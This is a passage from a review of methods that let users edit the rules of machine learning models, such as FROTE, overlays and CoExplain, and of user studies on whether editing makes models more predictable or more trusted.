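During the search, however, FROTE gives the two parts equal weight, because the number of future cases the rules will cover is unknown. With equal weights, the same model scores 0.85. If a new batch raises agreement to 95 per cent but lowers the F1 elsewhere to 0.77, that score rises to 0.86 and FROTE keeps the batch, even though the score weighted by coverage falls from 0.81 to 0.79. FROTE can therefore accept a change that improves results for the few people under the rule but worsens them for the many outside it.

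### FROTE's results

Alkan and colleagues tried FROTE on eight datasets with three learning algorithms: logistic regression, random forests and LightGBM, which also combines many decision trees. They again simulated the users, whose edits reversed a comparison in a surrogate rule, changed its value and added a condition from another rule. Each edited rule covered between 5 and 25 per cent of cases.

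On average, models trained on the augmented data scored up to 5.6 points higher out of 100 than models trained on the initial data, but for some combinations of dataset and algorithm the gain was close to zero. The largest gain was for logistic regression on wine quality, where agreement with the rules rose by 35 points and F1 on cases outside the rules fell by about two. Agreement rose by less than ten points in 21 of the 24 combinations, and results varied widely between runs. Adding synthetic cases improved most on relabelling when few or no training cases fell under the rule. This is encouraging for policy changes, since a new policy may concern people the lender has rarely dealt with.

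FROTE also accepts rules that are only probably right. Alkan and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who were wrong because the test cases still followed the old pattern. In the mushroom data, accuracy on the cases the rule covered rose by 25 points when the rule had a probability of 80 per cent and by 17 points when it had full confidence. The overall score showed no such clear pattern.

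They also compared FROTE with the overlay, using three edited rules at a time and 50 runs per combination. The table gives the average change in 1 − *J*, in points out of 100.

| Dataset and algorithm | Soft overlay | Hard overlay | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | −0.8 | −23.7 | +3.0 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | +0.1 | −21.5 | +4.1 |
| Breast cancer, LightGBM | +0.6 | −20.7 | +3.3 |
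| Mushrooms, logistic regression | +0.1 | −15.8 | +1.4 |
| Mushrooms, random forest | +0.1 | −15.3 | +0.9 |
| Mushrooms, LightGBM | −1.7 | −15.0 | +0.9 |
| Adult income, logistic regression | −1.5 | −10.7 | +2.5 |
| Adult income, random forest | +11.4 | −12.1 | +3.6 |
| Adult income, LightGBM | +10.2 | −1.8 | +24.0 |

FROTE did better than the soft overlay in eight of nine comparisons, though often by only a few points. The exception was the adult income dataset with a random forest, where the soft overlay gained about three times as much as FROTE. Alkan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that FROTE did better on all three datasets.

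The large losses from hard constraints came mainly from cases that the edited rules did not cover, where F1 fell by 27 to 31 points on breast cancer and by 16 to 17 on mushrooms. A rule that decided only the cases it covers could not cause these losses. The likely cause is that the overlay gives the opposite answer to every case that drops out of a rule. Reversing a comparison removes a large share of the cases the rule used to cover, so many answers flip at once.

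The comparison therefore disadvantaged the overlay, which Daly and colleagues designed for small corrections such as moving an age limit. It shows that FROTE handles drastic edits better, but not which method would better handle a change from 30 to 26.

FROTE does not guarantee the answer in any individual case. Retraining can change the model's answer to any case, whether or not the rule covers it, and the search checks only averages, which can miss changes that cancel out, as in EasyMiner. Alkan and colleagues recommend keeping a record of the rules and datasets and comparing the old and new models for unintended bias. *AIMEE*, the editor for developers, uses the same basic approach of relabelling cases and adding synthetic ones.

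### CoExplain turns a decision tree into a neural network

CoExplain (Chen et al., 2026) lets a user write or edit a decision tree, then converts the whole tree into a neural network. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron adds its weighted inputs to a constant called the bias and passes the result through a function.

In CoExplain's first layer, each question in the tree becomes a pair of neurons, one for "yes" and one for "no". For a feature *x* and a threshold *τ*, the "yes" neuron outputs 1 if *x* − *τ* is at least zero and 0 otherwise, while the "no" neuron does the reverse. The threshold is stored in the bias, so changing the age limit from 30 to 26 changes one number in each neuron.

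The next layers combine these outputs along the paths of the tree. If *p* and *q* are the outputs for two conditions, CoExplain computes:

- *p* and *q* = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1)
- *p* or *q* = min(1, *p* + *q*)

If both conditions hold, "and" gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1; if only one holds, it gives 0. CoExplain uses "or" in the final layer when several paths lead to the same answer. This "and" and "or" are the Łukasiewicz operations, which also work for values between 0 and 1.

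Chen and colleagues call this conversion exact, and it is if the first-layer neurons output only 0 or 1. But training works by making small adjustments and measuring their effect, and a neuron that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no useful signal. They therefore replace the jump with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at the threshold:

σ(*x* − *τ*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*τ* − *x*))

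The smooth version can disagree with the rule near the thresholds. For example, a tree might approve only applicants over 26 with an income over 50k, where income is measured in thousands.

| Applicant | Age condition | Income condition | Output for "approve" | Output for "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 30, income 60k | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Age 27, income 50.2k | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

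Both applicants satisfy the rule, but the network rejects the second because it combines two narrowly met conditions into a weak "and". A steeper curve would make such cases rarer, but when policy sets an age limit, the edit is about the people close to that limit.

Conversion can also change answers that the user never meant to touch. CoExplain explains an existing network with a surrogate tree, which agreed with the network in about 97 per cent of cases on average in Chen and colleagues' study. If a user edits one threshold in the tree and converts it into a network, the new network follows the tree everywhere, including in the 3 per cent of cases where the old network gave a different answer. Among 1,000 applicants, about 30 could get a different answer even though the user edited none of the rules that apply to them.

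### Training can rewrite the user's rule

Chen and colleagues turned a readable tree into a network because users often struggle to choose thresholds, and a network can learn better ones from data. CoExplain offers two kinds of enhancement. One adjusts only the thresholds and keeps the structure of the tree. The other can change all the weights, as well as spare neurons that start at zero, so it can add, drop or rearrange questions. CoExplain then fits a new surrogate tree and displays it beside the user's own, with a list of the changes. The user can accept all of them or only some.

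Training minimises a loss with three terms:

*L* = *L*(data) + *λ*₁ *L*(behaviour) + *λ*₂ *L*(tree distance)

The data term penalises wrong predictions on the training cases. The behaviour term penalises differences between the predictions of the newly fitted tree and the user's tree. Tree distance is the number of insertions, deletions and updates needed to turn one tree into the other. Users set *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ with two sliders, one for similar predictions and one for similar structure.

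Tree distance is awkward to train on because a separate program computes it by counting whole steps. Chen and colleagues therefore train another model that takes the network's weights and estimates the distance. As they write it, the third term is the squared gap between the estimated and actual distance. Taken literally, this rewards accurate estimates, but keeping the tree close to the user's would require penalizing the distance itself.

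The data term can undo an edit. Suppose the training data include 40 people aged 27 to 30 who met the other loan conditions and were refused under the old policy. With the user's new limit of 26, the data term counts all 40 as errors. If training moves the limit back to 30, those errors disappear, but the tree now differs from the user's on the same 40 people. If we simply count errors, the old limit gives the lower loss whenever *λ*₁ is below 1. Tree distance does little to prevent this, because it counts a threshold change as one update at most, however far the threshold moves.

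Enhancement therefore makes sense when the data are a better guide than the user. After a policy change, the user is the better guide, and training on old decisions pulls the model back towards the old policy.

Users can lock a threshold, which freezes the bias in both of its neurons while CoExplain adjusts the other thresholds. The rules a user wants to keep are less protected when CoExplain reorganises the whole tree. Chen and colleagues considered freezing those rules, but worried that this would reduce accuracy too much. They instead put a higher penalty on changing them, so CoExplain can still change them if that improves the results on the data enough.

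In the CoExplain user study, for example, one participant's first tree for predicting income was 66.0 per cent accurate. CoExplain made four changes that raised this to 71.8 per cent. The participant accepted them and made further edits, which lowered accuracy to 68.6 per cent, and CoExplain then raised it to 71.9 per cent. After another round, the participant kept a tree that combined their own work with CoExplain's and was 73.8 per cent accurate.

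### Comparing the methods

| | Soft overlay | Hard overlay | FROTE | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the edit take effect? | At once | At once | After repeated retraining | After conversion, with optional training |
| Will the model follow the edited rule? | Only if it agrees on the altered case | Yes, unless another edit interferes | More often than before, without a guarantee | Almost always before training, less certainly afterwards |
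| Who else can be affected? | Nobody outside the old and new conditions | People who satisfy both versions, and people who drop out of the rule | Anyone | Anyone on whom the old network and the tree differed, and after training anyone |
| Does the edit survive retraining? | Yes, as a stored patch | Yes, as a stored patch | Yes, if the altered data are used again | Only as far as locks and penalties protect it |

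The overlay is the obvious choice when a change must take effect the same day. Alkan and colleagues allowed FROTE up to 200 retrainings and stopped any run that took longer than 24 hours, so FROTE is better suited to changes that can wait overnight.

CoExplain is fast for the small models that Chen and colleagues used, which had about 150 neurons. A full tree with ten levels would need 20,460 neurons. Chen and colleagues estimated that a person would need 16 minutes to label enough heart disease cases to match CoExplain's results, while editing took an average of 3.4 minutes. But their participants had already been given the guideline rule used as the benchmark, which gave them a considerable advantage.

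If the new age limit is a legal requirement, the lender needs a hard constraint, and the rule should state every exception, including bankruptcy. If the limit is one consideration among many, a soft constraint is safer because the model can still reject a 28-year-old for other reasons.

Alkan and colleagues suggest using patches in the short term and then building the rules into the model itself. Someone then has to remove the patches. Suppose the lender later returns to a minimum age of 30 and retrains the model on the correct decisions, but forgets to remove the stored edit. The model correctly refuses a 28-year-old applicant, but the overlay then resubmits her application with her age changed to 31, and she gets a loan under the old policy.

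## Are edited models easier for their users to predict?

Researchers test predictability with forward simulation. They show people cases, ask them to guess the model's answers, and score them by the share of guesses that match. A matching guess counts as correct even if the model is wrong. For example, if the lender's model refuses a 28-year-old whom the new policy would approve, the correct guess is "refuse".

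The raw score can mislead. With two possible answers, tossing a coin scores 50 per cent on average, and guessing is easier when one answer is much more common. The lender's original rule list refused eight of the ten applicants in the earlier table, so someone who had never seen the rules could score 80 per cent by answering "refuse" every time. The test also mostly measures reading if people can see the rules while they answer, and memory if they can't.

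Edited models raise a more serious problem, because people can guess the model's decision correctly just by deciding the case the way they think best. For example, a loan officer who believes the age limit should be 26 might apply the new policy to all ten applicants without looking at the model. She would guess eight of the ten decisions correctly before the edit, missing applicants B and F, and all ten after it, although she would still know nothing about the model.

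### The CoExplain user study

The most direct evidence comes from the 2026 user study of CoExplain, the tool that converts a user's decision tree into a neural network. Chen and colleagues recruited 43 people aged 19 to 30 through a university mailing list and compared three conditions:

- **Read-only (15 people).** They saw a decision tree that explained an already trained network, and could not change it.
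- **Manual editing (14 people).** They wrote and edited their own tree, which became the model. The editor displayed the tree's accuracy but gave no other help.
- **CoExplain (14 people).** They also wrote and edited a tree, but could ask the program to improve its thresholds or structure.

All participants worked on three tasks: predicting whether a person's income, a house's price or a patient's risk of heart disease was high or low. Each task used four or five features and 20 cases. For each case, participants guessed the model's answer without seeing the tree, guessed again with the tree on screen, and then learned the model's answer and the correct one. The two editing groups could revise their rules as they went along.

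The table gives the percentage of guesses that matched the model's answer.

| Task | Tree on screen? | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | No | 66.6 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
| Income | Yes | 77.1 | 87.5 | 91.9 |
| House prices | No | 61.6 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| House prices | Yes | 61.9 | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| Heart disease | No | 60.5 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| Heart disease | Yes | 74.4 | 92.8 | 93.9 |

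Both editing groups did significantly better than the read-only group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The largest gap between manual editors and read-only users was on house prices, at almost 28 points. Both editing groups also rated their own understanding of the model's decisions higher. On a scale from −3 to +3, manual editors rated it at 1.69, CoExplain users at 1.36 and read-only users at 0.31.

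Chen and colleagues also write that the editing groups gained more from seeing the tree, but their figures support this only for house prices. On heart disease, seeing the tree raised the read-only group's score by 13.9 points, the CoExplain group's by 9.5 and the manual editors' by 3.6. The editing groups had less room to improve because they already predicted well without the tree.

Help from CoExplain reduced the work of editing. Manual editors made an average of 14 changes over 3.6 rounds in 7.2 minutes, while CoExplain users made nine changes over 1.6 rounds in less than half that time. CoExplain users accepted about 90 per cent of the changes it proposed.

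### What editing did to accuracy

Chen and colleagues had divided each dataset in two. They divided the income and heart disease data by sex, and the house price data by whether the house was more or less than 50 years old. They trained the read-only group's network on one part and derived the guideline rule from the other. They taught this rule to all participants as background knowledge. Dividing the data let them measure the final models' accuracy in two ways.

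| | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to turn the model's tree into the guideline tree | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |

On the original data, manual editing lowered the models' scores by 19 points, leaving them only about ten points better than a coin toss. The program's help recovered roughly half of that loss. On the guideline data, the edited models scored 22 and 26 points higher than the read-only one, but the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant and varied a lot between datasets.

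Whether the edits improved the models therefore depends on whom the models are for. If a lender changes its policy and the guideline describes the new one, the second row of the table matters more. But Chen and colleagues say the guideline data represents partial textbook knowledge and the original data represents real-world practice. By that description, the participants made their models easier to predict but worse at their real-world task.

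### Understanding the model or agreeing with it?

All participants learned a guideline that the original model did not follow. Read-only participants then had to predict that model, a network trained on different data. Manual editors had to predict the models they had built, whose trees were on average only three changes away from the guideline. The guideline was therefore much more useful for predicting the editors' models than the original one, so some of the gap in scores would have appeared even if nobody had learned anything from editing.

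On house prices, people in the read-only group evidently did not follow the tree they were shown. The trees matched their networks in about 97 per cent of cases, so anyone who traced each house through a typical tree would have scored about 97 per cent. The group scored 61.9 per cent with the tree on screen, almost the same as without it.

The instructions may partly explain this result. They told participants to predict the model's answer, but also warned that the model could be wrong and told them to use their own judgement. One read-only participant complained that "some portions don't really make sense", because in one branch having more bedrooms made the predicted price low. Someone who distrusts such a branch may answer with what they think the model should predict. The editors rarely faced this conflict, since they could remove any branch that looked wrong.

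The editors' comments suggest that both understanding and agreement played a part. One editor said, "I know the rule well because I created it", which is a reason to expect real understanding. Psychologists have found that people remember material better when they produce it themselves (the generation effect). Another said that the "AI's predictions mirrored my thought process", which shows only that she agreed with the AI.

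The CoExplain group provides a partial check, because the program had changed some of their rules. Their final trees were about twice as far from the guideline as the manual editors' trees, yet these users predicted their models about as well as the manual editors did. They may have learned something about their models, perhaps by comparing the old and new trees. But the CoExplain models were also slightly more accurate on the guideline data than the manual ones, so the models' answers may have followed the guideline just as closely despite the different structure.

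An earlier experiment suggests roughly how often people could predict an edited model just by assuming it agrees with them. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people recruited online to predict incomes in 20 cases. A program fitted rules to each person's answers, and the person then edited the rules to describe how they really decided. In 20 further cases, the edited rules gave the same answer as the person 80.7 per cent of the time, up from 77.5 per cent before editing, but the improvement was not significant.

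So people who asked themselves "what would I decide?" might correctly predict a model built from their own rules about four times in five. The manual editors in the CoExplain study scored 80.6 per cent on incomes when they couldn't see the tree. The close match is probably luck, since the two studies used different people, cases and features. But a score of that size could come from people consulting their own opinions.

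Chen and colleagues report that they assigned participants to groups at random, but the 14 manual editors appear to be the same 14 people whose requests had shaped CoExplain's design. Both groups are labelled E1 to E14, and the analysis uses the earlier group's guesses. If they are the same people, they could not have been assigned to the CoExplain group, so the comparison between manual editors and CoExplain users was not fully randomised.

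Agreement still has practical value. A lender's staff will be surprised less often by a model that follows the policy they know, whatever the reason. But a new employee who doesn't share the editor's views won't benefit in this way. And if the editor is wrong about heart disease, she will easily predict a model that makes the same mistakes, but those mistakes will be bad for her patients.

### How to separate the two

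An experiment could ask participants what they would decide in each case and what they think the model will answer. The CoExplain study asked only the second question. The most important cases are those where the person and the model disagree.

Suppose two users each guess the model's answer on 100 cases, and each user's own answer would match the model's on 85 of them.

| | Correct where user and model agree (85 cases) | Correct where they disagree (15 cases) | Total |
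|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 82 | 6 | 88 |
| Second user | 75 | 13 | 88 |

Both users score 88 per cent, but the first would have scored almost as well by giving her own decision every time. The second understands far better where the model's decisions differ from her own.

To test whether editing itself makes a model easier to predict, researchers could give each edited model to a second person who receives the same training and studies the rules for as long, but cannot change them. Both people would then predict the model's outputs. If the editors did better on cases where they disagreed with the model, editing would be a plausible reason. Some editors should also have to make a change they think is wrong, as staff sometimes do when a policy changes, so that editing a model does not always mean agreeing with it.

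Another option is to use features that participants have no intuitions about. In a pilot for *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) found that people could answer questions about diabetes rules by intuition, paying little attention to the rules. For the main experiment, they invented a disease and replaced features such as age with minerals such as magnesium and zinc, so that participants had to read the rules. An editing study could do the same, but it would also remove the expertise that is the reason for consulting people.

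### Earlier studies of editing and explanation

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues partly avoided the problem of agreement in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), which tested EluciDebug, an email sorter that lets users change the weight of words. The 77 participants had little or no programming experience. The sorter had to separate messages about hockey from messages about baseball, and started with only ten labelled examples. For 30 minutes, 40 participants could see the sorter's words and add, remove or reweight them, as well as label messages. The other 37 could only label messages.

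The test of understanding used a different sorter, which nobody had edited. Participants saw three short messages about swimming and tennis and learned that these were the sorter's only training examples. They then predicted how it would sort 12 new messages and explained why. The researchers graded only the explanations, because a prediction could be right by luck. The EluciDebug group scored 15.8 out of 24 on average, and the label-only group scored 10.4.

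Agreement with an edited model cannot explain that difference, but the EluciDebug group had another advantage in the test because they could see a display of the sorter's important words, which the label-only group lacked. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious link to swimming or tennis, where the EluciDebug group scored 6.8 out of 8 and the label-only group scored 2.8. The groups did about equally well on obvious words. No group could see the words without also being able to change them, so the benefit may have come from the display rather than the editing.

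Participants also learned little about the part of the model they could not edit directly. The sorter favoured the folder with more messages, and EluciDebug showed this in a chart beside the words. But its users scored only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about folder size, and most people in both groups got none right.

As with CoExplain, the effect on accuracy depended on how the researchers measured it. When each sorter used a small set of words, the edited sorters had an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the label-only sorters. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained the sorters on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. That group had labelled an average of 182 messages each, compared with 47 for the EluciDebug users.

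In an older study, *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009), 13 students without a computer science background received printed emails from an employee of the energy company Enron. A program had sorted the emails into four folders. Each student spent 15 minutes with each of three kinds of explanation: the rule behind the decision, a list of keywords, and a similar email from the same folder. The students corrected the program's reasoning by writing on the printouts.

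Nine of the 13 participants ranked the rules as the easiest to understand. Stumpf and colleagues also gave them a small forward-simulation test, in which they predicted the folder for one new message with each kind of explanation. Nearly everyone predicted correctly from rules and from keywords, but only four did when shown similar messages as examples. Rules clearly worked better than examples here, but one message per person for each kind of explanation is too few to tell rules from keywords. The rules also came from a more accurate program, which sorted 75 per cent of messages correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the program behind the other explanations.

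The written corrections changed nothing during the session, so Stumpf and colleagues later tested their effect offline, using the corrections to keywords and similar messages but not those to rules. When they turned the corrections into constraints on the program's word weights, accuracy fell by about five points for keywords and three for similar messages, compared with using only the corrected folders. When they instead treated the user's chosen words as a second classifier that helped train the first, accuracy rose for 11 of the 13 students who had corrected keywords. The same sensible corrections could therefore make the program more or less accurate, depending on a method the user never saw.

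The *AIMEE* studies of 2023 used a working tool, which brought them closer to real rule editing. They also collected participants' views on the benefits and drawbacks of rules and evaluated the tool's usability. The 23 participants read the rules correctly, but because *AIMEE* retrains the model on altered data, a user can understand a new rule and still wrongly predict the model's decision about a particular applicant.

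### How well do people read rules?

People can read small sets of short rules, at least after some training. In their main experiment, Yuan and colleagues analysed the answers of 303 people who read 18 rules about eight features, with at most three conditions per rule. One group saw the rules as ordinary text. The other three groups saw them in a table with a column for each feature and the values shown as words, graphics or both.

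In one type of question, people had to find what most of the rules predicted for a person with, for example, high calcium, counting only the rules that matched that person. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent in all four groups, but answers took more than 40 seconds per question with the text version and about 19 seconds less with the tables. In another type, people had to find the most common value of a mineral among the rules that predicted high risk. The tables shortened these answers by 7 to 11 seconds, again with almost no effect on accuracy.

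These questions were easier than predicting a model's answer because participants only had to count the predictions of the matching rules. A rule list uses the first matching rule, and other models may give some rules more weight. Yuan and colleagues also excluded people who failed a test on how to read the rules, and the CoExplain study screened participants in a similar way. Both experiments therefore provide little evidence about users who open a rule editor without instruction.

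Larger models are harder for users to predict. Yuan and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that longer rules and repeated terms can affect people's speed, accuracy and confidence, and they warn that lists of more than about ten rules can be daunting. Chen and colleagues limited their trees to four levels and 16 endpoints for this reason, so the prediction scores from their study may not carry over to a lender's model with 40 rules.

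No layout works best for everything. In one experiment reviewed by Yuan and colleagues, tables worked better than trees and lists, but in another, trees worked better than tables. In a third, structured text worked better than either when people had to find the conditions that led to a given action. Ma and colleagues compared a rule-set editor with a tree editor in a preliminary study with 20 people. They chose rule sets because seven of the ten people who edited a tree said it could not represent how they really made decisions. One said he sometimes started with age and sometimes with education, while a tree always starts with the same question.

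Untrained users may misread the word "and" in a rule. The rule "education = Masters and income > 200k" covers only people who meet both conditions, but in everyday English, "we approve people with a Master's and people earning over 200k" covers anyone who meets either. Someone who reads the rule in the everyday way will expect an extra condition to let more people in, when it can only keep people out. Smart-home rules can also be ambiguous about timing. "If it is raining, close the window" could apply only when the rain starts or for as long as it lasts, and in the second case the window would close again whenever someone opened it.

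People also tend to assume that a model uses the information they would use. In the EluciDebug experiment, the label-only group correctly named obvious words, such as those about swimming, but missed most of the others. Participants in Stumpf and colleagues' study objected to words that the sorter did rely on, and one described "day", "soon" and "listed" as "incredibly arbitrary keywords". Users who assume this may misjudge a strange rule even after reading it, although they will predict the effects of a sensible rule well without reading it.

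Asking users how confident they feel is not a reliable way to catch such errors. In a small study, Ma and colleagues found no significant link between people's confidence in their income predictions and their accuracy. They also added a button to their rule editor that counts how many of the user's past decisions conflict with a rule. A model editor could offer the same kind of check on predictions by asking users to guess the edited model's output for a few cases before showing it.

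## Do people trust a model more when they can edit it?

Control over a model can raise people's trust in it, lower it or make no difference. The results depend partly on which of three meanings of "trust" researchers use.

Stated trust is the trust people report in a questionnaire, for example by rating how reliable a system seems. Reliance means acting on the model's output, such as accepting its answer instead of giving one's own. Trust is calibrated when people rely on the model where it is right and not where it is wrong. One simple measure of calibration is the share of the model's right answers that a user accepts, minus the share of its wrong answers the user accepts.

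Suppose a lender's model decides 90 of 100 applications correctly. A loan officer accepts 72 of the 90 correct decisions and 8 of the 10 wrong ones, or 80 per cent of each. She then edits a rule, feels more confident and accepts all 100 decisions, although the edit affected none of these applicants. Her reliance has risen from 80 to 100 per cent, but her calibration, the percentage of correct decisions she accepts minus the percentage of wrong ones she accepts, is zero both times. A colleague who accepts 81 of the correct decisions and two of the wrong ones relies on the model for 83 applicants and has a calibration of 70 points (90 − 20).

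Most experiments on user control have measured trust with questionnaires, which are the easiest way to study it. Among studies of rule editing, Lee and Teo's work on RuleEdit (2026) came closer to measuring calibration, because it recorded whether users accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

### Editing rules for tic-tac-toe

In *Building Trust in Interactive Machine Learning via User Contributed Interpretable Rules* (2022), Guo, Daly and colleagues tested how interactivity and visual displays affected trust and satisfaction. Their program predicted the winner of a tic-tac-toe game from the state of the board. According to *Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (2024), the program gave a prediction and the rule behind it, then the user could accept or change either.

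Teso and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the tic-tac-toe study, wrote that people were more satisfied when they could create, edit and remove rules. They did not mention a gain in trust, and later in the same overview called the link between interaction and trust "under-explored". A loan officer, for example, can enjoy using a rule editor and still distrust the model enough to check every decision. Tic-tac-toe rules are also easy to edit, since anyone who knows the game can tell whether a rule about three in a row is correct.

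It is unclear how much the edits changed the program's predictions. *Unpacking Human-AI interactions* describes a program that did not update its prediction in response to user input. Teso and colleagues group the program with the overlay, which applies edits after the model has made its prediction. Both descriptions could be right if an edit affected only later predictions. If users saw no effect, the chance to edit was enough to make them more satisfied.

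Rules can also raise trust when nobody edits them. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people gave a system higher trust ratings when it provided explanations, with no significant difference between explanations given as rules, pictures or ordinary language. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that rule-based explanations often made people rely more on a model's predictions, including wrong ones. A study of editing therefore needs a comparison group that can read the same rules but not change them.

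Interactivity may also have its own effect on trust. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people who could explore how different inputs would change the answer rated their trust at 4.22 out of 5 on average, substantially higher than with static explanations. However, exploring a model this way doesn't change it.

### Adjusting a model's answers

The best evidence that people rely more on a model when they can control it comes from forecasting. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016; journal version 2018) asked people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some could adjust the model's forecasts, while others had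 to use them unchanged.

| Experiment | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| First (288 people in a laboratory) | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Second (816 people online) | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | 71% |
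| | Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | 68% |

People wanted some control over the forecasts but hardly cared how much, and they didn't use all they were given. On average, those allowed to change the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles changed them by 5, and those allowed up to 2 changed them by 1.33. Dietvorst and colleagues also repeated the first result with a different forecasting task.

The groups with some control made more accurate forecasts and earned more money, mainly because more people in those groups used the model. Earlier research had found that people's adjustments often make a model's forecasts worse, but here the limits on adjustments kept any damage small. If the model is off by 17.5 percentiles on average and nobody can move a forecast by more than 2, the average error cannot exceed 19.5.

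These participants changed individual outputs rather than rules, like a loan officer who can overrule the model on individual applications. If she edited a rule, she would also change the answers for people she has not looked at, with no two-point limit on the damage in each case. The finding makes it plausible that people would rely more on a model with editable rules, but it doesn't show that they would be right to.

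A third experiment measured what people thought of the model after using it. For the first ten forecasts, some of the 818 participants had to use the model's answers unchanged, while others could adjust them. Those who could adjust them were more satisfied, more likely to believe the model forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose it for the next round. Everyone used the same model, so these differences came from being able to adjust its answers rather than from its accuracy.

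### Correcting errors can lower trust

The main contrary result comes from *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). The researchers showed 153 people photographs in which a program had drawn boxes around human faces. One group only marked each result as right or wrong. The other also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and believed the program would learn from these corrections. The researchers had prepared all the program's answers in advance, so the corrections had no effect.

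The people who corrected the boxes reported less trust in the program and thought it less accurate, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the three rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues suggested that these people remembered the errors better because they had spent time repairing them.

The two groups differed in what they did and in what they believed about the program. Six years later, the same researchers separated these differences in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). They combined some of the old data with data from new participants, 107 people in total. Everyone saw a program that was right 80 per cent of the time. Half of the groups corrected boxes, and half were told that the program updated itself between rounds.

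This time, neither difference had a significant effect on stated trust. The gap in perceived accuracy between people who corrected boxes and people who did not was just short of significance. Those who corrected boxes reported a more negative change in the program over time. According to the paper's abstract, corrections lowered trust, but the paper's trust test does not support this. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the 2020 result now looks less certain.

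Honeycutt and colleagues ran two experiments with a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and showed the five words that had most influenced each answer. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the answers and rated the words, and some also replaced or reordered the words. Across 144 online workers and 94 students, neither kind of feedback significantly changed how much participants said they trusted the program. In both experiments, every group thought the program became more accurate over time, although its accuracy stayed at 80 per cent.

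Their explanation is that a face is either there or not, so correcting a box feels like fixing a faulty program's mistakes. Choosing the most important words is partly a matter of opinion and may feel more like teaching. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and the two tasks also differed in other ways. For example, the text program showed reasons for its answers, while the face detector showed only boxes.

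Users may edit a rule to change a policy, such as by lowering the age limit for a loan, or to correct an error, such as a blood-pressure threshold that misses heart disease. If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, correcting an error is more likely to make people distrust the model.

### Weak and strong models

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, compared the effects of giving people control over a weak model and a strong one. They asked people to imagine sorting their boss's emails about hockey and baseball with the help of a program. In one experiment the program was trained on 16 emails and was 76.5 per cent accurate, and in the other it was trained on 200 and was 94.4 per cent accurate. Each experiment had 180 participants, who each reviewed 20 emails and then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

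Some participants gave no feedback to the email sorter, some confirmed or corrected its answers, and some named the three most useful words in each email. Half of each group also saw the three words that had most influenced the sorter. The researchers promised to apply the feedback after all 20 emails, but participants never saw an updated sorter.

With the weak sorter, both kinds of feedback raised stated trust, while explanations lowered it. Among people who saw explanations, 81 per cent justified their frustration ratings by saying, in effect, that the sorter was not good enough, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Many complained about the words it used. Most of the words participants chose themselves were not among the sorter's top three.

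Feedback had no clear overall effect on trust in the strong sorter. But people who had to name useful words without seeing which words the sorter used trusted it less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw an explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback if they can't see why the program needs it or how to help. Rule editing largely avoids this problem because users have to see a rule before changing it.

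Compared with giving no feedback, naming useful words made people rate the weak sorter as less accurate but trust it more. They had noticed its errors, as participants did in the face experiment, but probably trusted it more because they expected their feedback to fix them.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Accuracy of the model | Did users see their changes take effect? | Measure | Effect of control |
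|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2016), first two experiments | Off by 17.5 percentiles | Yes, in the forecasts | Reliance | Rose |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak sorter | 76.5% | No, promised for later | Stated trust | Rose |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, strong sorter | 94.4% | No, promised for later | Stated trust | No overall change, lower in one combination |
| Honeycutt and colleagues (2020), faces | Rising, falling or constant | No | Stated trust | Fell |
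| Honeycutt and colleagues (2026), faces | 80% | No | Stated trust | No significant change |
| Honeycutt and colleagues (2026), texts | 80% | No | Stated trust | No significant change |

The model's initial quality matters. Smith-Renner and colleagues used the same task and the same kinds of feedback in both experiments, but giving feedback raised trust only in the weak sorter. When they later applied the feedback, naming words improved the weak sorter by 9.7 percentage points and the strong one by only 1.4. Initial quality cannot explain everything, though, because the weak sorter was about as accurate as the programs in the 2026 experiments, where control did not raise trust.

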